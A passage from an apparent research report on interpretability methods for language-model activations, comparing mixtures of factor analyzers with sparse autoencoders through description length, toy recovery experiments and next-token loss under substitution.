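The left side is the number of bits needed to name component k and then transmit x with that component's density. The right side is the code length under the whole mixture plus −log₂ rₖ(x) extra bits. Hard assignment therefore adds almost no bits when one component is clearly responsible for x. In the invented two-dimensional example, each component had a responsibility of one half for the activation at (2.5, 2.5). Naming either one adds one bit, because the other would have worked equally well.

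With the bits-back argument, the sender can recover the wasted bits by using them to carry other data. Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Zemel applied the argument to autoencoders in the early 1990s, and Brendan Frey and Hinton later turned it into a practical coding scheme. Suppose the sender has other data to send. For the activation at (2.5, 2.5), the sender can use the next bit of that data to choose which component to name. The receiver decodes the activation, works out that the two responsibilities were equal, and reads the bit from the sender's choice.

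The same method works for unequal responsibilities. The sender picks component k with probability rₖ(x), using data waiting to be sent as the source of randomness. The average excess over −log₂ p(x) is the entropy of the responsibilities, −Σₖ rₖ(x) log₂ rₖ(x). The receiver recovers that many bits of the waiting data on average, so the net code length is −log₂ p(x). Adding routing bits to a likelihood would therefore count the choice of component twice.

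Shafran and colleagues train their MFAs by maximizing likelihood, so the training objective already includes the bits needed to name the component. A rare component becomes responsible for an activation only if it fits well enough to make up for its long label. A TopK SAE's reconstruction loss has no term for naming the support, so two supports with the same error give the same loss, even if one is common and the other almost never occurs.

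For block-sparse dictionaries, Fel and colleagues derive a comparable cost from a probability model. They assume that each block is active independently with probability q and that the coordinates of an active block are uniform inside a ball. The most probable code then minimizes

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² ln(((1 − q)/q) × V)

where σ² is the noise variance and V is the volume of the ball. The factor (1 − q)/q is the cost of naming a block, and V is the cost of giving its coordinates. If 16 of 8,192 blocks are active on average, (1 − q)/q is 511, which corresponds to 9 bits per block. Including the small cost of saying that the other blocks are inactive, the total is 167 bits. Counting the possible sets of 16 blocks gives 164, so the two approaches nearly agree. Because V grows with the number of dimensions, a larger block has to reduce the error by more before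 it is worth activating.

The likelihood alone isn't enough to compare MFAs and SAEs. An SAE doesn't define a density, so computing its likelihood would first require choosing distributions for its supports, coefficients and residual. The likelihood also measures how many bits it takes to describe an activation very precisely, including its noise, whereas the block-sparse comparison allows a stated error.

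An older method, from Yi Ma and colleagues in 2007, includes both the label and an allowed error. It uses description length to divide data into groups that lie near different subspaces. A point in a group containing m of the n points needs −log₂(m/n) bits for its label, plus the bits for its position within the group. They computed the position bits with the same smooth formula, ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ), that Fel and colleagues later used for blocks. Their algorithm starts with many small groups and merges them as long as the total number of bits falls, so the number of groups depends on the balance between label bits and position bits.

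Guoshen Yu, Guillermo Sapiro and Stéphane Mallat compared the two kinds of model in image restoration. They described each image patch with one Gaussian from a small mixture and treated the principal axes of all the Gaussians as a structured overcomplete dictionary. The only choice of directions is which Gaussian to use, whereas an ordinary sparse code allows any subset of directions. They argued that fewer choices make the estimate more stable when the image is damaged. Their argument concerns noise rather than message length, but it depends on the same difference in the number of possible sets of active directions.

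### A full account for Gemma layer 6

The published reconstruction errors allow a rough comparison of complete descriptions. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues measured an error of 0.800 for the MFA with 32,000 components and 0.592 for the SAE with 65,536 directions. The account below adds these assumptions:

- The tolerance δ is below 0.592 per dimension, so the sender has to correct the residuals of both models.
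- Each model's residual is equally large in all 2,304 dimensions.
- Each coefficient takes 8 bits.
- Each decoder weight takes 16 bits, and 100 million activations share this cost.
- All components are equally common, and so are all supports of the SAE.
- The SAE has an L0 of 50.
- The MFA's published error also holds under hard assignment.

If the residual is equally large in every dimension, correcting an error e takes 1,152 × log₂(e/δ) bits. Correcting the MFA's error therefore takes 1,152 × log₂(0.800/0.592), or 500, more bits than correcting the SAE's, whatever the value of δ.

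| Part of the description | MFA, 32,000 components | SAE, L0 = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Component or support | 15 | 586 |
| Coefficients | 80 | 400 |
| Decoder | 130 | 24 |
| Extra residual | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 725 | 1,010 |

The MFA's description is 285 bits shorter, although its error is 35% higher. The component label is the smallest item in its column, so the result would be almost the same without counting the label's bits.

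Both totals leave out the 1,152 × log₂(0.592/δ) bits of correction that the two models share. For δ = 0.1 this is 2,956 bits, which brings the totals to 3,681 and 3,966, a difference of only 7%. Correction then makes up 94% of the MFA's message and 75% of the SAE's. The MFA has the shorter message, but its components account for less of the activation.

### The missing L0 and the other assumptions

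The SAE's L0 has the largest effect on the result, but Shafran and colleagues don't report it. They identify the SAE only as the Gemma Scope model with 65,536 directions, but *Gemma Scope* includes several SAEs of that width for each layer, with different L0 values. If the SAE that produced the error of 0.592 had an L0 of 34 or less, its description would be shorter than the MFA's. At an L0 of 100, its description would take 1,899 bits, more than two and a half times the length of the MFA's.

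The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The last column gives the highest L0 at which the SAE would have the shorter description, with its error fixed at 0.592.

| Assumption | MFA total | SAE total, L0 = 50 | SAE shorter up to L0 of |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 725 | 1,010 | 34 |
| 3 bits per coefficient | 675 | 760 | 43 |
| MFA error 10% higher under hard assignment | 884 | 1,010 | 43 |
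| Decoder shared by 10 million activations | 1,893 | 1,227 | 87 |
| The same, with 8,000 components | 1,106 | 1,227 | 43 |
| δ = 0.8, so no correction | 225 | 1,010 | 9 |

The third row is there because the published MFA error uses the soft sum, which would take far too many bits to send. Hard assignment probably gives a somewhat larger error. With an L0 of 50 for the SAE, the MFA's error could rise from 0.800 to about 0.95 before the two descriptions were equally long. Some indirect evidence suggests that the real increase is smaller. Shafran and colleagues plot how an MFA builds up its reconstruction as parts are added in order of size, and they describe the path as having just two segments, one for a centre and one for the offset within that region. This suggests that a single component dominates, but they show only two activations. Measuring the error again with only the largest component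 would show how much it actually rises.

If the decoder's bits are spread over only 10 million activations, the large MFA's 811 million parameters add about 1,300 bits to each description. The SAE then has the shorter description at an L0 of 50. But a sender who expects to transmit so few activations can use a smaller mixture. The MFA with 8,000 components has a larger error (0.896), but its decoder is a quarter of the size, and its description is again shorter than the SAE's.

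The assumption about the residual probably overstates the extra bits the MFA needs for the correction. If only half of the residual directions had variances above the tolerance, and the MFA's variances were 35% larger in each of them, the extra correction would take 250 bits instead of 500. However, the MFA might leave out a few directions with very large variances, and we can't determine whether it does from the average error alone.

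In contrast, treating all supports as equally likely puts the SAE at a disadvantage. A code that used the frequencies of the SAE's directions to save one bit per active direction would shorten its description by 50 bits, whereas the MFA can save at most 15 bits on its label. But for the two descriptions to be equally long, such a code would have to cut the number of bits used for the SAE's support almost in half, to 301. Nobody has published the frequencies needed to check whether this is possible.

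Repeating the calculation for other layers, with the same assumptions and an L0 of 50, gives these totals.

| Model and layer | MFA-1K | MFA-8K | MFA-32K | SAE | SAE shorter than best MFA up to L0 of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 | 1,121 | 814 | 725 | 1,010 | 34 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 371 | 155 | 181 | 1,010 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 1,637 | 1,020 | 825 | 1,122 | 34 |

The totals are comparable only within a row, because each row leaves out a constant that all its totals share, and this constant differs between rows. The table omits layer 8 of Llama, where the SAE's published error is so high that it may be a mistake. The Llama row again assumes an SAE with 131,072 directions. The errors used for that row have only two significant digits, so rounding could change the difference between the SAE and the largest MFA by about 70 bits in either direction.

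On Gemma layer 18, the MFA has a clear advantage at any realistic L0. The two methods have almost the same error there, so the SAE's total length is greater by nearly all of the extra bits it needs for its support and coefficients. The best mixture at this layer has 8,000 components. Going to 32,000 adds only 2 routing bits and shortens the correction by 73 bits, but the larger decoder adds 97.

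## Activations that are sums of features and activations that fall in separate regions

The comparisons so far took each method's reconstruction error as given. That error depends on how well the method's assumptions match the activations. A sparse dictionary treats an activation as a sum of several parts, while an MFA treats it as a point in one region. Under the same accounting, either can win easily on data that suit it. (The worked examples in this section are this report's own arithmetic.)

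### A sum and a choice

Bhalla and colleagues write the first hypothesis as

x = Σᵢ mᵢ, summed over the few features i that are active

where each mᵢ is a point on that feature's manifold, a smooth low-dimensional shape such as a circle or a curved sheet. If every shape is a ray, this becomes the usual assumption behind SAEs, that a feature is one direction with a varying strength. They call the model an "additive mixture of manifolds", but it is a sum and not a mixture in the sense used for MFAs.

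The MFA relies on the second hypothesis, that each activation comes from a single region with its own local directions. Older subspace clustering methods also assume that each point has one region label, which they try to recover. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an activation that is a sum of features has no such label, because it can involve several features at once. An algorithm for such sums has to group directions instead of activations.

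Suppose an activation encodes a weekday and a colour, each as a point on a circle of radius 1, in two perpendicular planes. A block-sparse dictionary needs two blocks of two directions each. A centre placed among the data represents one day and one colour together. It can't represent Tuesday alone, because the colour always adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, which puts every activation at least 1 away from the weekday circle. Seven days and twelve colours therefore need 84 centres. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this result for dictionaries of points. An MFA's loadings help, because they let a component vary along both circles near its centre, but each component still covers only a patch of the combined surface. If six patches cover each circle, the combined surface needs 36 components.

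### Four active features out of 128

The numbers grow quickly with more features. Take 128 features in a space of 128 dimensions, each with its own three-dimensional subspace and an average of zero. Four are active at a time, and all sets of four are equally likely. A block-sparse dictionary needs 128 blocks. A mixture that reconstructs the activations equally well needs one component for every set:

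C(128, 4) = (128 × 127 × 126 × 125) / 24 = 10,668,000

The message for one activation is the same length in both cases. The two cases differ only in the dictionary term, calculated here with the formula from the block-sparse study.

| | Block-sparse dictionary | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks or components | 128 | 10,668,000 |
| Directions in each | 3 | 12 |
| Bits to name the choice | 23 | 23 |
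| Coordinates per activation | 12 | 12 |
| Free numbers in the dictionary | 48,000 | 14.8 billion |
| Dictionary bits per activation, N = 100 million | 0.006 | 1,973 |
| Dictionary bits per activation, N = 1 trillion | almost 0 | 0.3 |

With 100 million activations, the mixture's dictionary alone adds nearly twice as many bits per activation as sending the 128 raw numbers at 8 bits each. With a trillion, the dictionary adds almost nothing per activation, although a person would still have over ten million components to name. Training is also a problem because each component needs at least 12 activations to determine its 12 directions, so the whole mixture needs at least 128 million, even without noise.

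A smaller mixture can still explain part of the variance. If the features have equal variance and are nearly perpendicular, hard assignment gives roughly these results.

| Features covered by each component | Components needed | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 25% |
| 2 | 8,128 | 50% |
| 3 | 341,376 | 75% |
| 4 | 10,668,000 | 100% |

Each further quarter of the variance takes between 31 and 64 times as many components.

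These counts assume that features combine freely. If only a thousand sets of four features ever occurred, a mixture of 1,000 components would be enough, and the component label would take 10 bits instead of 23. So a mixture can handle sums when few combinations occur, but it fails when the features are close to independent.

### Regions with unrelated directions

Suppose activations fall in 1,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions that no other region uses. An MFA and a global dictionary must both store 11,000 vectors, but the dictionary needs 11 of them for each activation. Identifying those 11 takes 122 bits, while identifying one of the MFA's 1,000 components takes 10. An SAE that allows only non-negative strengths needs two directions for each local axis, so its dictionary grows to 21,000 directions, and identifying the 11 active ones takes 133 bits.

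The SAE's code is longer because it can also describe combinations that never occur, such as the centre of one region with the local directions of another.

A block-sparse dictionary avoids most of this overhead. With 1,000 blocks of 11 directions and one active block, it needs 10 bits to identify the block, the same as the mixture, and one extra coordinate for the strength of the centre. If the blocks have only three directions, each region needs four of them, and identifying 4 of 4,000 blocks takes 43 bits. A block-sparse dictionary therefore loses little when the data come from separate regions, whereas a mixture can need an impractical number of components when the data are sums of features.

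The result also depends on the local directions being unrelated across regions. If all 1,000 regions varied along the same ten directions, a global dictionary would need only 1,010 vectors, but the MFA would still store 11,000. Some repetition seems likely in language models. Shafran and colleagues found loadings that track letter case and punctuation, and many kinds of words can vary in those ways. Measuring the angles between the subspaces of different components would show how much the directions repeat.

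### The toy recovery experiment

Fel and colleagues tested how well features can be recovered from synthetic sums, using 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half of the features were line segments. The others were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices, each occupying two or three dimensions. They placed each feature in the space with a random rotation. They also centred the features and scaled them to the same average size so that large shapes such as the Swiss roll would not dominate the training loss.

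Each data point is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen features, with no noise. The features' dimensions add up to about 237, so their subspaces have to overlap, but the four active in any one data point never occupy more than 12 dimensions. Training used 300,000 points and evaluation used another 100,000. Each method used its best setting from a sweep.

The score measures whether a method isolates each feature. Fel and colleagues match each feature to the block whose activity best predicts when the feature is present. They then reconstruct the feature's contribution from that block alone and compute the R² of that reconstruction. For the SAE, they use as many of the best-fitting directions as the feature has dimensions.

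| Method | Average R² per feature |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse designs | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| MFA subspaces, added | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, modified | 0.85 |
| SMixAE, as published | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA, as published | 0.38 |

An SAE can get a low score here even if it reconstructs well. It could represent a circle exactly with two perpendicular directions, but both would usually have to be active. It could instead use six directions spaced 30 degrees apart and activate only the nearest, with a positive or negative strength. This halves the number of active directions and leaves only about 2% of the circle's variance unexplained. But the score uses just two directions per circle, and two of the six cover only a third of the circle, so R² would be about 0.33. Fel and colleagues argue that this kind of fragmentation is the best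 solution for an SAE when L0 is tightly limited, because L0 counts each dimension of a feature separately.

In an earlier toy experiment with 48 shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found that L0, the number of directions active for each input, affects how an SAE fragments the shapes. When L0 was too low, unrelated shapes shared directions. At an intermediate L0, a small group of directions spanned each shape. When L0 was too high, redundant directions were active for every point, which they call dilution.

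SMixAE (Francel, 2026) groups its code into experts, each with a small number of coordinates. It passes the activation through a linear layer and a nonlinearity that shrinks negative values, then projects each expert's part down to those few coordinates. It keeps the experts with the largest norms across a batch. Several experts can be active for one activation, so SMixAE does not have to choose a single component as an MFA does. Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinearity, so that coordinates could take either sign freely, and selected experts separately for each activation. These two changes raised R² from 0.71 to 0.85 and made SMixAE much more like a block-sparse dictionary.

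An MFA averages its components instead of adding them, because responsibilities sum to one. If each component had learned exactly one feature, and the four active features each had a responsibility of one quarter, the MFA would reconstruct each feature at a quarter of its true size. The error would be (3/4)², or 56% of the variance, giving an R² of 0.44. This is close to the measured 0.38 per feature and to the MFA's overall R² of about 0.47. But this can't be the whole explanation, because keeping only the largest component would then lower the overall R² to 0.25. In the description-length comparison, which probably used the same data, doing so barely changed the R². The fitted components may therefore each cover more than one feature.

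Fel and colleagues also add the subspaces instead of averaging them. They pick the few that best fit an activation and find all their coordinates together by least squares. The resulting R² of 0.88 suggests that the MFA learned useful subspaces and that the averaging was the main problem. However, the procedure can include a short period of further training as a block-sparse dictionary, and they don't make clear whether the 0.88 includes it. They also call the procedure a heuristic, because a model that assumes one component per activation doesn't justify adding several.

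### What the toy data assume

The toy data satisfy the block-sparse assumption by construction, because every point is a sum of four low-dimensional parts. The best free-decoder design also had four active blocks, each with four dimensions. The features are centred on zero and combine at random, so there are no clusters for a mixture to fit. The experiment shows that block-sparse training can recover this structure when it exists, although recovery isn't guaranteed. It doesn't show that neural activations have this structure, which Fel and colleagues present only as a hypothesis.

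The score is also based on the assumption that activations are sums of features. The perfect mixture with 10,668,000 components reconstructs every point exactly, but its R² would be almost zero. Each feature appears in 333,375 components, and the score matches it to only one, which is active for about one in 333,375 of the points that contain the feature. This is a fair result if the goal is to isolate features, but the score doesn't measure how well a mixture describes whole activations.

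A toy dataset with separate regions could use 128 random centres in 128 dimensions, each with three random local directions, and draw every point from a single region. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but we can predict much of the outcome. An MFA with 128 components matches the data exactly, as does a dictionary of 128 blocks of four directions with one block active per point. The right block contains the whole activation, whereas an unrelated block contains on average only 3% of its squared length, so choosing the block in which the activation's projection has the largest norm almost always works. An SAE with 512 directions can also reconstruct every point with four active, but identifying those four requires 31 bits, compared with 7 for identifying one of the 128 blocks.

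This toy example would therefore distinguish an MFA from an SAE, but it would barely distinguish an MFA from a block-sparse dictionary with the right settings. If the dictionary had to keep four blocks active, as in the additive toy example, three of them would describe nothing useful.

A harder toy example would place two centres in the same direction from the origin, one twice as far away as the other. The blocks for both regions would then contain the direction of the centres, and a little noise could make the wrong block's norm larger. The reconstruction would be only slightly worse, but the block's label would be wrong. An MFA would avoid most of these mistakes because it also uses the distance to each centre.

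### Evidence that real activations are sums

The clearest sign that activations are sums of features would be a feature that keeps the same directions in different contexts. Fel and colleagues found an example in the vision model DINOv3 by rendering twelve 3D models of objects under a moving simulated sun. The norm of one block followed the brightness of the scene across the objects. If each object had its own region with unrelated directions, representing lighting would require a different block for each object. This is one selected block in one model, so it shows that some features are shared but not how many.

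Bhalla and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and examined their response to sentences that differed only in the year. Most of the SAEs had some directions that were active for years with a particular final digit and others that were active for years in a particular decade. Ten digits and 20 decades are enough to identify all 199 years in the test, so these SAEs describe a year partly as a sum of a final digit and a decade. But SAEs can only describe activations as sums, so they might impose this structure on activations that don't have it.

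The same study found that weekdays lie roughly on a circle, years on a helix and colours on a curved surface. Most of these tests varied one concept in a fixed sentence template, so they show the shape of each concept but not whether it combines with other concepts by addition. The SAEs spread each shape over many more directions than it has dimensions, as they did in the toy example with a high L0. The MFA's low explained variance on the same layer would also be consistent with activations that are sums of features, unless the MFA was too small.

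### Evidence for separate regions

Many of the components that Shafran and colleagues found have a clear theme, such as films or emotions, and neighbouring components often cover related themes. The activations could still be sums of features. In the example with weekdays and colours, a component centred on "Tuesday and red" would also look coherent, even though each activation is the sum of a weekday feature and a colour feature.

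Adding components to the mixture may be a more informative test. If activations came from a fixed number of separate regions, the error would stop falling once the mixture had a component for each region. In Shafran and colleagues' results, each doubling between 1,000 and 8,000 components reduced the error by 6.5% on Gemma layer 6 and 7.3% on Llama layer 22, and each doubling between 8,000 and 32,000 still reduced it by 5.5% and 6.1%. On Gemma layer 18, the reduction per doubling fell from 4.8% to 2.2%, so activations there look more like they come from a limited set of regions. It is also the only Gemma layer where the MFA matched the SAE's error. This evidence is weak because each layer has only three mixture sizes, and the error would also keep falling if a region were curved.

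In *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, Li and Sarwate (2025) looked for regions of different dimension, which they call strata. They embedded 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news articles, using the last hidden layer of several language models. They then trained a mixture of seven dictionaries, each with 32 directions. The dictionaries use between 8 and 32 active directions, and a learned gate assigns each dictionary a weight for every embedding. They divided the embeddings into five strata and counted the principal components needed to explain 75% of the variance in each.

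| Model | Dimensions needed per stratum | Average active directions per stratum |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 5 to 15 | 19.5 to 20.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 to 16 | 11.7 to 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3 to 12 | 17.0 to 22.9 |

Li and Sarwate conclude that the embeddings form a collection of local manifolds of different dimensions. The number of active directions differs between strata, but the gate provides little support for the conclusion in RoBERTa. Giving all seven dictionaries equal weight would produce an average of exactly 20 active directions, and every RoBERTa stratum is within 0.7 of that. Li and Sarwate fixed the number of strata at five, so the analysis couldn't show whether five was right. The texts also came from distinct sources, which makes some clustering likely regardless of the embeddings' geometry. The main results don't include a single dictionary trained on the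 same embeddings, so we can't tell whether the mixture describes the embeddings better than a single dictionary would.

### Varying dimension fits both hypotheses

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the geometry of input embeddings, the vectors a language model stores for the tokens in its vocabulary. For a given token, they counted how many others lie within a distance r of it. On a smooth manifold of dimension D, this count grows roughly as r to the power D, so a plot of its logarithm against log r is a straight line with slope D. A significant change of slope is evidence that the embeddings do not lie on a manifold with low curvature.

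They also tested a looser model, the fiber bundle, in which the slope may fall as r grows but may not rise. This allows a token's surroundings to have more dimensions at short distances than at long ones. All four language models they studied had tokens that violated the manifold hypothesis. GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B also had tokens that violated the fiber-bundle hypothesis, while Pythia-6.9B did not. In GPT-2, the estimated dimension near a token varied widely, with at least three peaks in its distribution.

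These results are stronger evidence against one smooth surface of constant dimension than for separate regions, because the dimension can also vary when activations are sums of features. For example, an activation that combines two circles can vary in two ways, while one that combines five can vary in five. This could also explain Li and Sarwate's strata.

The results also concern vectors that the model looks up before its first layer, whereas SAEs and MFAs usually decompose activations from later layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities in the embeddings can persist into a model's output under certain conditions, but their proof doesn't establish whether middle-layer activations are sums of features or fall in separate regions. If the dimension varies in those layers too, giving every MFA component ten loadings is a poor match. Shafran and colleagues chose a uniform rank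 for simplicity and describe it as a conservative approximation.

### A test using directions that exclude each other

An SAE could help to distinguish the two hypotheses through the directions that are active together. Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, to these patterns:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if direction i is active and −1 if it isn't. The number hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other directions.

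In an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, groups of strongly coupled directions corresponded to temperature, colour and political bias. The method also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracks the uncertainty of scientific measurements.

If activations fall into separate regions, directions from different regions should almost never be active together, so the couplings between whole groups of directions should be strongly negative. If activations are sums of independent features, the couplings between unrelated groups should be close to zero. Negative couplings within a group wouldn't distinguish the two hypotheses, because directions such as those for Monday and Tuesday exclude each other under both. Bhalla and colleagues used the couplings to find groups of directions but did not run this test.

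## Loss in the original model when activations are replaced

Squared error and description length compare a reconstruction with the original activation, but they leave out the network that produced it. The substitution test puts the reconstruction back into the network and measures how much worse the network predicts. It treats an SAE and an MFA in exactly the same way, because all it needs from either is a vector of d numbers. (The worked examples in this section are this report's own arithmetic.)

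### The test and its scale

The test takes three runs on the same held-out text.

1. The network runs normally. Its average next-token loss is CE_clean, where the loss for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave it.
2. The network runs again with every activation x at one layer replaced by its reconstruction x̂. The later layers continue from there, and the loss is CE_recon.
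3. The network runs a third time with the activations at that layer ablated, meaning overwritten with a fixed vector. The loss is CE_abl.

Loss recovered places the second result on a scale set by the other two:

loss recovered = (CE_abl − CE_recon) / (CE_abl − CE_clean)

A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the average loss unchanged, 0 means it does no better than the fixed vector, and a negative score means it does worse. The fixed vector is all zeros in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, but *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the mean activation. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports both the zero-ablation score and the increase in loss, CE_recon − CE_clean, which needs no ablation.

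The plain increase in loss is easier to interpret. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures it for SAEs on nine language models. On Gemma-2-2B, the loss rises from 3.107 nats (units of the natural logarithm) by 0.089, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 8%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rises by 0.115 nats with a standard SAE and by 0.065 with a variant that handles the activations' first principal component separately and restores it afterwards.

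The next table converts the two Qwen results into loss recovered, assuming that zero ablation would raise the loss to 12 nats, about the same as uniform guessing, and that mean ablation would raise it to 7.5 nats.

| SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B | Increase in loss (nats) | Score, zero ablation | Score, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.115 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| First component restored | 0.065 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

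The variant's increase in loss is 44% smaller, but with zero ablation the two scores differ by only 0.005. Mean ablation roughly doubles this gap but can't reverse the order, because with either ablation the score falls linearly as CE_recon rises. The order can reverse when a reader compares scores from papers that use different ablations. For example, with the losses assumed here, a score of 0.985 with zero ablation corresponds to an increase of 0.142 nats, while 0.980 with mean ablation corresponds to an increase of only 0.100 nats.

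The score also depends on where in the network the activations are replaced. Overwriting the whole residual stream at every position removes all information about the text, so CE_abl is very high and almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well. Overwriting one MLP output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. If that raised the loss by only 0.2 nats, a reconstruction that raised it by 0.065 nats would score 0.68. This may partly explain why the Switch SAE and its baseline both scored lower on MLP outputs than on the residual stream.

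Some papers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original output probabilities and the new ones. If a bad reconstruction raises the probability of the correct token, the loss falls, but the divergence is still positive because the output differs from the original network's.

### Why squared error and loss can disagree

Squared error treats all directions alike, whereas later layers depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. For small errors that raise and lower the loss equally often to first order, the increase in loss is roughly

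½ Σᵢ hᵢeᵢ²

where eᵢ is the error along direction i and hᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Take two directions with curvatures 10 and 0.1. Method A makes errors of 0.1 and 1, for a squared error of 1.01 and a loss increase of 0.10. Method B makes errors of 0.4 and 0.2, for a squared error of 0.20 and a loss increase of 0.80. Method A has five times the squared error and an eighth of the effect on the network.

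A mixture with one centre for each token in the vocabulary and no loadings would be an extreme case of this problem. It would replace every occurrence of "bank" with the average activation for "bank", which keeps the token's identity but drops all the context that earlier layers had added. Its squared error would still be low in a layer where token identity accounts for most of the variance. But if the replacement came after the last layer, the network would have to predict the next token from the current one alone. At an earlier layer, attention could recover some context from the tokens at other positions.

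The invented numbers below compare this model with one that keeps the context but slightly blurs everything. The loss is 3 nats for the intact network, 12 under zero ablation and 7.5 under mean ablation.

| Reconstruction | Variance explained | Loss | Score, zero ablation | Score, mean ablation | Score, token centres as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token centres only | 0.90 | 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0 |
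| Context kept, slightly blurred | 0.85 | 3.3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The token centres have the lowest squared error. They also score 0.72 against zero ablation, which looks respectable even though they represent no context. The last column uses the token centres as the ablation, so a reconstruction can score above zero only by preserving context. This ablation would be a useful third baseline for comparing mixtures with dictionaries.

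The example is relevant to real MFAs because many of Gemma's components are narrow and centred on a single token. Shafran and colleagues also show such a component in Llama, centred on the token "National", whose loadings vary with how the word is used in context. An MFA can therefore keep context in its loadings. Running the substitution test twice, once with centres alone and once with the loadings added, would measure how much of the useful context ten directions retain.

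### What is known about the errors of SAEs

In 2024, Wes Gurnee called SAE errors "pathological" because substituting an SAE's reconstruction raised the loss more than a random perturbation of the same length did. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two later studies that qualified this finding. The effect disappeared when the comparison used perturbations along the difference between two real activations instead of random directions. Networks seem to be more sensitive to directions in which their activations vary, and SAE errors are no worse than other perturbations in those directions.

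Engels and colleagues then studied the errors themselves, using public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 247,000 activations from The Pile. They fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error vector. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

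Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. The researchers extrapolated that even a very wide SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with an L0 near 60, would leave about 19% of the variance unexplained, including about 12 percentage points from nonlinear error. This suggests that adding directions at a fixed L0 won't remove the error, though the estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the measured widths.

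Nonlinear error contributed to the rise in next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size. This supports using squared error as a rough guide to loss when comparing similar SAEs on the same layer, but it doesn't show whether an MFA with the same squared error would raise loss by the same amount. An MFA that assigns an activation to the wrong component moves it to a plausible location in the wrong region. This resembles a step from one real activation towards another, which did more harm than a random step of the same length in the earlier results. But an MFA may also discard noise that later layers don't use, which would do less harm.

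### Equal error, different information

Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this for readouts, which are linear predictions of some quantity from the activations. A readout's distortion is the squared difference between the predictions of two ridge regressions (linear regressions that penalize large weights), one fitted to the original activations and the other to the reconstructions. In the paper's two-dimensional example, both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25 and one active direction per activation. One distorts the first readout by 0.037 and leaves the second intact, while the other does the reverse.

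The two measures also weight omissions differently. If a method drops a direction whose squared size, summed over the n examples, is σ², squared error rises by σ². When the number of retained dimensions is the only constraint, the total readout distortion rises by

(σ² / (σ² + nλ))²

where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. With nλ = 1, a direction with σ² = 100 adds 0.98 and one with σ² = 4 adds 0.64. Squared error makes the first direction 25 times as important as the second, but for readouts it is only about 1.5 times as important. Both measures would still keep the larger direction first, so a difference in what survives has to come from other constraints, such as sparsity.

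Deshpande added this distortion to the training loss of SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 directions and about 32 active. He trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens each. In each pair, one SAE used the new loss and the other used the ordinary loss, with the same starting weights and data.

| Measure | New SAE compared with its ordinary twin |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.06 to 0.31% lower |
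| Readout distortion | 10.6 to 11.4% lower |
| KL divergence from the original output, web text | 1 to 2.6% lower |
| Accuracy at identifying an indirect object | 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower |

The last test uses sentences in which the network must predict which of two named people receives something. The new SAEs did slightly better than their twins on ordinary text but worse on this task, though their squared errors were almost the same. So average loss on ordinary text isn't enough to compare an MFA with an SAE. An MFA might preserve the common uses of a word but lose the relation between two names, and few tokens in a web page depend on such a relation.

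Training can also target the network's output directly. The end-to-end SAEs mentioned in the section on parameters do this, and Deshpande cites later work in which briefly fine-tuning on KL divergence and squared error recovered much of the benefit of end-to-end training. A comparison should therefore fine-tune both methods or neither. Fine-tuning an MFA this way would probably worsen its fit as a probability model, so its responsibilities might no longer be reliable.

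### Mixtures that replace a layer's computation

The closest published evidence on mixtures and next-token loss comes from replacing a layer's computation rather than reconstructing activations. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) replaces an MLP layer with a Mixture of Decoders. The usual sparse replacement is a transcoder, a very wide MLP trained to imitate the layer with only K of its hidden units active, so the transcoder's output is a sum of K fixed directions.

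A Mixture of Decoders instead activates K experts, each of which is a whole linear map:

output = Σₙ aₙWₙᵀz

Here z holds the hidden units, all of which may be active. The weight of expert n is aₙ, which is zero for all but K experts. Storing tens of thousands of separate matrices would take far too many parameters, so all experts share one matrix D. Expert n only rescales D's columns by its own vector cₙ, giving Wₙ = D diag(cₙ). If no entry of cₙ is zero, Wₙ has the same rank as D, so each expert can use the full output space.

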